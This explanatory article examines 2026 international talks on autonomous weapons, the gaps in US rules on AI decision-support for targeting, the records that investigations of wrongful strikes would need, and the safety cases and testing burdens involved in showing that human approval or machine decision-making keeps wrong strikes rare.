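At a meeting in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from a draft text, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The removed safeguards included requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The account comes from three people familiar with the closed negotiations, so the two governments' reasons for each deletion are not known.

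The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the draft. Before it met, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

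The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

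Supporters of a treaty argue that it is difficult to protect civilians when the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. The UN human rights office has also raised concerns about accountability and warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

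Opponents of a ban have argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that prohibiting them could prevent useful advances. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States suggested that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for instance by making weapons more accurate.

Existing law applies, but it does not specify how predictable a weapon must be or whether a person must examine each target. A treaty could settle both questions. States could also negotiate one outside the convention, where no single country could veto it, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind them either if they stayed out.

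### Which rules cover decision-support systems?

Most of these proposals concern weapons that select their own targets. In the farm truck case, software recommended the target and a person approved it, so many of the rules would apply only partly or not at all.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes. The duty to verify applies whatever tools the attacker uses. |
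| Article 36 review | Disputed. It depends on whether the software counts as a "means or method of warfare". |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if the software is part of a weapon system. |
| Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI | Yes, but it is guidance, not a binding rule. |
| Reporting laws on the directive and autonomous weapons | Generally not. |
| AI Guardrails Act | Its limit on weapons is met if a person authorises the attack. |
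| Red Cross's proposed treaty | No. It concerns autonomous weapons. |
| UN draft | The deleted requirement to check targets came closest. |

The memo on responsible AI applies more widely than the other American policies but is weakly enforced. Four of the ten officials surveyed by the Government Accountability Office said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles. KJZZ reports that the office responsible for teaching those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

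CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring more decision-support systems under Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing, understandable displays and operator training. However, a system that leaves the choice of target to a person would probably count as semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. For senior officials to review such software before its use, the Pentagon would have to change the exemption as well as the definition of a weapon system.

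### Records an investigator would need

To divide responsibility for the farm truck strike, an investigator would have to reconstruct what the software produced and what each person knew at the time.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Original images and sensor data, with times and viewing angles | Whether the pipes were visible, and whether a better view was available |
| Scores for every category, and the threshold | Whether "ordinary truck" was a close second, and whether someone had lowered the threshold |
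| Model version and settings | Whether engineers can reproduce the error |
| Other intelligence used, with its date and source | Whether the ranking relied on old or duplicated information |
| The reviewer's screen | Whether the operator had any warning or evidence against the label |
| Review time and sources opened | How much checking took place |
| Each approval, with the person's name and reasons | Who decided what, and on what basis |
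| Test results and earlier error reports | What the developer, ministry and commander knew beforehand |

An investigator needs the model version that was used in the strike, which is easy to overlook. If engineers install a corrected model the next day and nobody keeps the old one, the new model might label the same image "truck, 0.9", and the company could claim that its software does not make this mistake. The investigator also needs the exact input, because a compressed copy of the image may produce a different score.

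The review time from a single case can mislead an investigator. A log showing 60 seconds does not show whether the operator was studying the image or answering a telephone. Records from the whole shift would show whether the operator spent longer on doubtful targets, whether they ever rejected any, and how many targets were waiting. If 200 were waiting, the investigator should also ask who set the staffing level.

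Pentagon policy already requires some of this record-keeping. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not list what a system must record for each strike. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a separate instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction covers the use of AI in writing software, so it would not by itself preserve the farm truck's image or score.

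The investigator also needs access to the logs, which neither the unit that carried out the strike nor the software company should be able to alter or delete. Much of the material will be classified, and "relevant personnel" need not include anyone outside the military. The official findings on the Minab school strike, for example, were still unpublished months after the attack. Complete logs would not help the farmer's family bring a claim if only people working for the state that fired the missile were allowed to read them.

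## What would a safety case for human judgement have to prove?

The main claim in the safety case would be that human judgement prevents wrong strikes. Engineers would divide it into supporting claims and attach evidence to each one. They would also list the doubts, sometimes called defeaters, that could undermine the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly. A field report that the software had labelled pipes "rocket launcher", for example, would contradict a claim that it never makes that mistake. Other defeaters give a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If testers discovered that their test images were near-copies of the training images, their accuracy figure would still be correct, but it would no longer support a claim about new images.

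Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. For British military systems, Defence Standard 00-056 calls for a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies this standard to AI where appropriate and requires project teams to include the particular risks of AI in the wider safety case. Under the ministry's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), safety case reports, where a project needs them, are due when officials approve the next stage of an acquisition.

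A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the engineers who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open. A similar mistake in targeting would be to assume that human approval makes strikes safe because people have always approved them.

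### The case for human approval

Military safety cases usually deal with accidents such as fires and premature explosions, so using one to cover attacks on the wrong target would extend the method. For a recogniser whose reports a person must approve, the top claim could be that, in stated conditions, the team will approve attacks on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian and friendly objects the software examines. This limit is invented, and setting a real one would be a political decision as well as a technical one. In the earlier example of a district with 9,950 harmless vehicles, the invented limit would still allow up to nine wrong approvals.

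To support the top claim, the team first needs to know how well it performs in the stated operating conditions. The Ministry of Defence requires tests across all the conditions a system is meant for, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases, and separate data for training, testing and final verification. The main reason to doubt such results is that an enemy chooses some of the conditions. Testers may include trucks carrying pipes, timber and scaffolding but leave out a load that later causes an error.

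The software must also signal when it is outside those conditions. Testers can feed it images from unsuitable angles or sensors and count how often it raises an alert. Under the British directive, teams must demonstrate that it responds safely to such inputs and monitor the environment during use. Unfamiliar objects are harder to cover, because software that flags the ones testers thought of may still miss others. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser gave no useful warning in 2021, because it reported high confidence even though it was usually wrong.

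The reviewer needs independent evidence and enough time to use it. A second source may add nothing if whoever produced it relied on the software's report. Trials with planted false reports could measure whether reviewers have the evidence and time they need at the workload of the busiest expected day. The directive says a subject-matter expert "should" check AI output that supports important or risky decisions, which makes the check a recommendation, since the directive uses "must" for obligations.

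A safety case would have to prove that reviewers can refuse a target and that they refuse the right ones. Inspectors can check that the system treats no answer within the time limit as a refusal, and that an abort order still gets through when communications are poor. They can also use records of rejected targets to see whether reviewers refuse in practice. But a reviewer who rejects a planted error in a trial may not reject a real one when a general has been waiting all week for that target, and testers cannot fully reproduce that pressure.

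Finally, the armed force has to show that it finds and corrects errors. The evidence would include investigations after strikes, a register of known faults and test results for each corrected version. The British directive requires teams to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make a network worse at something it used to do well. Undiscovered errors are the most serious threat to this claim. If investigators find only one wrong strike in ten, two known errors would mean about 20 in total.

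A developer can gather much of the evidence about the software before anyone uses it. But evidence about how people reject or correct its output comes mostly from a working headquarters, so nobody can complete the safety case before deployment. A cautious force could first use the software only to cue cameras, where an error wastes time, and collect records before connecting it to strike decisions.

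### The testing burden

Small error rates are expensive to demonstrate. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a system with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, which is 2,995 after rounding up

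Dividing 3 by the maximum acceptable error rate gives the approximate number of error-free trials needed. A limit of 1 in 100 needs about 300, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a single error raises the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,740, and two errors raise it to about 6,300.

A system that meets the required error rate can still fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. A manufacturer that wants to pass reliably needs either a much better system or a much longer test.

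The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers use 3,000 images from 100 flights, with 30 similar images from each. If the correlation between results within a flight is 0.5, the standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5. The images then count as about 194 independent trials, which support a limit of about 1 in 65.

Testing each combination of conditions separately requires many more trials. Five kinds of landscape, four kinds of weather and three ranges of viewing angle make 60 combinations, which would need about 180,000 error-free trials. Testers could pool the combinations, but a low average error rate could hide a dangerously high rate in one of them. They may also have to repeat many of the trials for a new version of the software. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges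 that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

Testing the software and its human reviewer separately takes almost as many trials as testing them together, if the reviewer is tested on the software's real errors. Suppose the software wrongly reports 1 in 50 harmless objects and the reviewer approves 1 in 20 of those wrong reports, which gives a combined rate of 1 in 1,000. Showing that the software's rate is below 1 in 50 takes 149 error-free trials, and showing that the reviewer's is below 1 in 20 takes 59, or 208 in total. But each of the reviewer's trials needs a real software error, and at 1 error in 50 objects, collecting 59 of them means running the software on about 2,950 harmless objects. Planted errors would avoid most of those runs, but they support the claim only if reviewers catch them about as often as real ones.

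Wide-area searches have the same problem. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would need truth data for an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which the chapter calls infeasible. They would have to know, for instance, whether a suspected tank outside a military base was a real vehicle on the road or a decoration at an armoury.

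The shortcut above implies that searching 3,000 square kilometres (about a fifth of Connecticut) without a false alarm would be enough to support that limit. A system that just met the limit would produce about 13 false alarms over an area almost as large as the state, which would let testers estimate its false-alarm rate to within roughly a factor of two.

Pentagon policy does not specify how much testing is enough. In the Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) compare two versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version called for testing to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence" and does not specify how to meet that standard. The newer wording is more realistic, since no finite test can guarantee performance. But without a specified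 error rate and confidence level, a programme manager could accept 300 trials when an independent tester would ask for 3,000.

### The case for letting the machine decide

The top claim of the rival case is that a weapon selecting its own targets within set limits will hit the wrong ones no more often than people would. In the British directive, the Ministry of Defence accepts that where AI replaces a human decision, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. But its example is route planning, and its policy on military AI is based on meaningful human control, so equal accuracy would not be enough to justify an autonomous weapon.

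| Supporting claim | When a person approves each target | When the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is known in stated conditions | Needed for the team | Needed for the software alone |
| The system signals when it is outside them | The reviewer receives the warning | The weapon must also respond safely |
| The reviewer has independent evidence and time | Needed | Dropped |
| Refusal is possible and occurs | Needed for each target | Dropped for each target, but a commander may need to stop the weapon |
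| The force finds and corrects errors | Needed | Needed, with faster detection of repeated errors |
| The sensors can establish that a target is lawful | The reviewer may supply missing facts | Added |
| People make at least as many errors at the same task | Not needed | Added |
| A named person limits the area, time and targets | Useful | Added |

Supporters of the rival case can point out that it drops the claims about reviewers, which have the weakest evidence. If the reviewer catches hardly any errors, the approval step adds delay but little protection. If the software also meets the required error rate by itself, the argument for removing the reviewer is reasonable.

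But the added claims would be hard to prove. Showing that the machine performs at least as well as people would require a fair comparison of the two, which armed forces have not yet published. Even if the machine matched people on average, many drones could share the same error and attack harmless trucks before anyone noticed a pattern.

The safe response also depends on the weapon. The directive calls for teams to choose between designs that "fail safe", usually by stopping, and designs that "fail operational", by continuing to work. A drone hunting for rocket launchers can usually hold fire when the scene is unfamiliar, but if a ship's defensive system holds fire, a missile may get through and kill the crew.

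Britain's Military Aviation Authority warns in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) that the differences between AI and ordinary software may create risks that are hard to quantify in the overall safety case. It also says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the wider system to contain the AI's errors. Human approval is one possible mitigation, but an independent transponder check or a hard geographical boundary could also serve, so a system without a human reviewer would not have to rely on the recogniser alone.

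The Department of War is developing a guidebook on testing autonomous systems that addresses the "novel challenges of removing human operators".

### An incoming missile at sea

The case for human approval is weak when a ship is defending itself against a sea-skimming missile, because a reviewer has almost no time to obtain independent evidence. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water, a missile flying five metres above the waves comes over the radar horizon at about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second it arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in about 30. The ship's interceptor also needs part of that time to reach the missile.

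The case for the machine is stronger. Few civilian objects fly that low and that fast towards a warship, so the radar track provides much of the evidence that the object is a threat. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in this kind of uncluttered setting. The commander exercises judgement earlier, when deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and which directions it may fire in.

The claim about lawful targets still needs careful limits. Iran Air 655 was climbing thousands of metres above the Vincennes, so a rule restricted to fast objects just above the water would have excluded it. A friendly jet returning to its carrier might fit a looser rule, as the Tornado fitted Patriot's profile of an anti-radiation missile. Testers cannot fire 3,000 live missiles at a ship, so they would have to rely largely on simulation and recorded tracks, checked against a smaller number of live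 trials.

### A tank in open desert

A tank is easier to detect on bare ground than in a town, and testers can measure recognition by driving known vehicles across a range. Establishing which side a vehicle belongs to is harder. If both sides use the same model of tank, even a classifier that always identified the model correctly would not satisfy the safety case's top claim.

A person often has time to help. A drone may be able to watch the tank for ten minutes while an officer checks the map of friendly units, sends a transponder challenge and calls the neighbouring brigade. If trials show that reviewers make these checks under a realistic workload and stop attacks on friendly tanks, the case for human approval is stronger than the case for letting the machine decide alone.

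The case for letting the machine decide becomes more plausible if only the enemy operates that model of tank and the commander can keep friendly and neutral forces out of the area. It still needs evidence that the weapon will not attack a crew who have surrendered. Jamming may cut the weapon off from its human reviewer, but losing the link provides no evidence about the tank. A weapon that has lost its link should attack only if somebody has already established that these conditions hold.

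### A person in a city street

In a street, a person's status can depend on what they are doing and why. Ramos gives the example of someone in an upstairs window who could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. An engineer cannot list every relevant condition in advance, and testers would struggle to collect 3,000 independent cases in which they knew each person's true status. Actors could play some of the parts but would not reproduce the full range of behaviour in a city under attack.

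The machine's safety case therefore fails on two of its main claims, because its performance is unknown and its sensors may not establish that the person is a lawful target. Adding an approval button does not fix this. A reviewer who watches the same silent video for 15 seconds also lacks independent evidence, and might approve the attack because of the software's label. The case is stronger for someone with hours of surveillance, knowledge of the street and freedom to wait, though Ramos's experience shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong.

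A force could still use the software to reduce harm, for example by warning a crew that children have entered the area. A missed warning would leave the crew no worse informed than before, as long as they kept looking for themselves. The Ministry of Defence states that teams must not adopt AI where the problems of assuring it present too much risk. On the present evidence, that rule should rule out using a recogniser's label as the basis for attacking a person in a street.

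### Who does the testing?

In Britain, project teams and their suppliers gather much of the evidence. The Ministry of Defence describes verification data as data that a separate team uses to check performance. It calls its directive an "aiming point" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI by 2025. The directive is public, but the ethical risk toolkit in its second part generally is not, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a tool created with the ministry's science laboratory.

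The Pentagon separates developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults during design, from operational testing, which examines whether ordinary troops can use a system in realistic conditions. Operational testing is especially important for human approval, because tests in a developer's laboratory do not show how a tired reviewer behaves. Since 1983, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has overseen operational testing independently of the armed services. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

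Less than six months later, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Hegseth, 2025) cut the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel, and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth, the defence secretary, said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

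Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026 that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing office. This agrees with Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), which counted 94 people before the order. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a steeper cut, from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. The difference probably reflects vacant posts, although the positions in a table from the Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 before the order. The same table shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

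The GAO table shows that the office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024, so Toh and Ayoub's figure of 268 weapon systems is out of date. Scanlon explains that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so not all of the 92 removals represent lost oversight. The published totals do not show how many of the programmes used recognition software.

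The auditors still concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the programmes that remained. Staff told the GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. However, the office set up new units for cyber and space, and some processes became simpler. Scanlon notes that the audit identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

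The Pentagon responded to the draft audit with technical comments. Hegseth had already defended the wider policy in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He argues that troops also face danger when useful weapons arrive late. But with recognition software, civilians and friendly forces bear some of the risk accepted during acquisition, because a fault that nobody tested for may first appear in a strike.

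Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do all the office's work, according to CBS News. In its annual report for 2025, DOT&E called for investment in recruiting, training and retaining test staff, including AI specialists. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to fulfil its duties. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Warren and Norcross (2026), Democrats on the Senate and House armed services committees, argued that the Pentagon was not meeting that requirement.

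Companies still hold other evidence. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The review found that contractors often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon relied on vendors to monitor themselves. A safety case built from such material would rely on suppliers to check their own claims.

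Public access to test results has also narrowed. By 31 July 2026 the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives a defence official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to profile American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is more persuasive for future reports than for old ones, which anyone could have copied while they were online. Warren and Norcross pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version of each report, and asked Hegseth to restore the collection.
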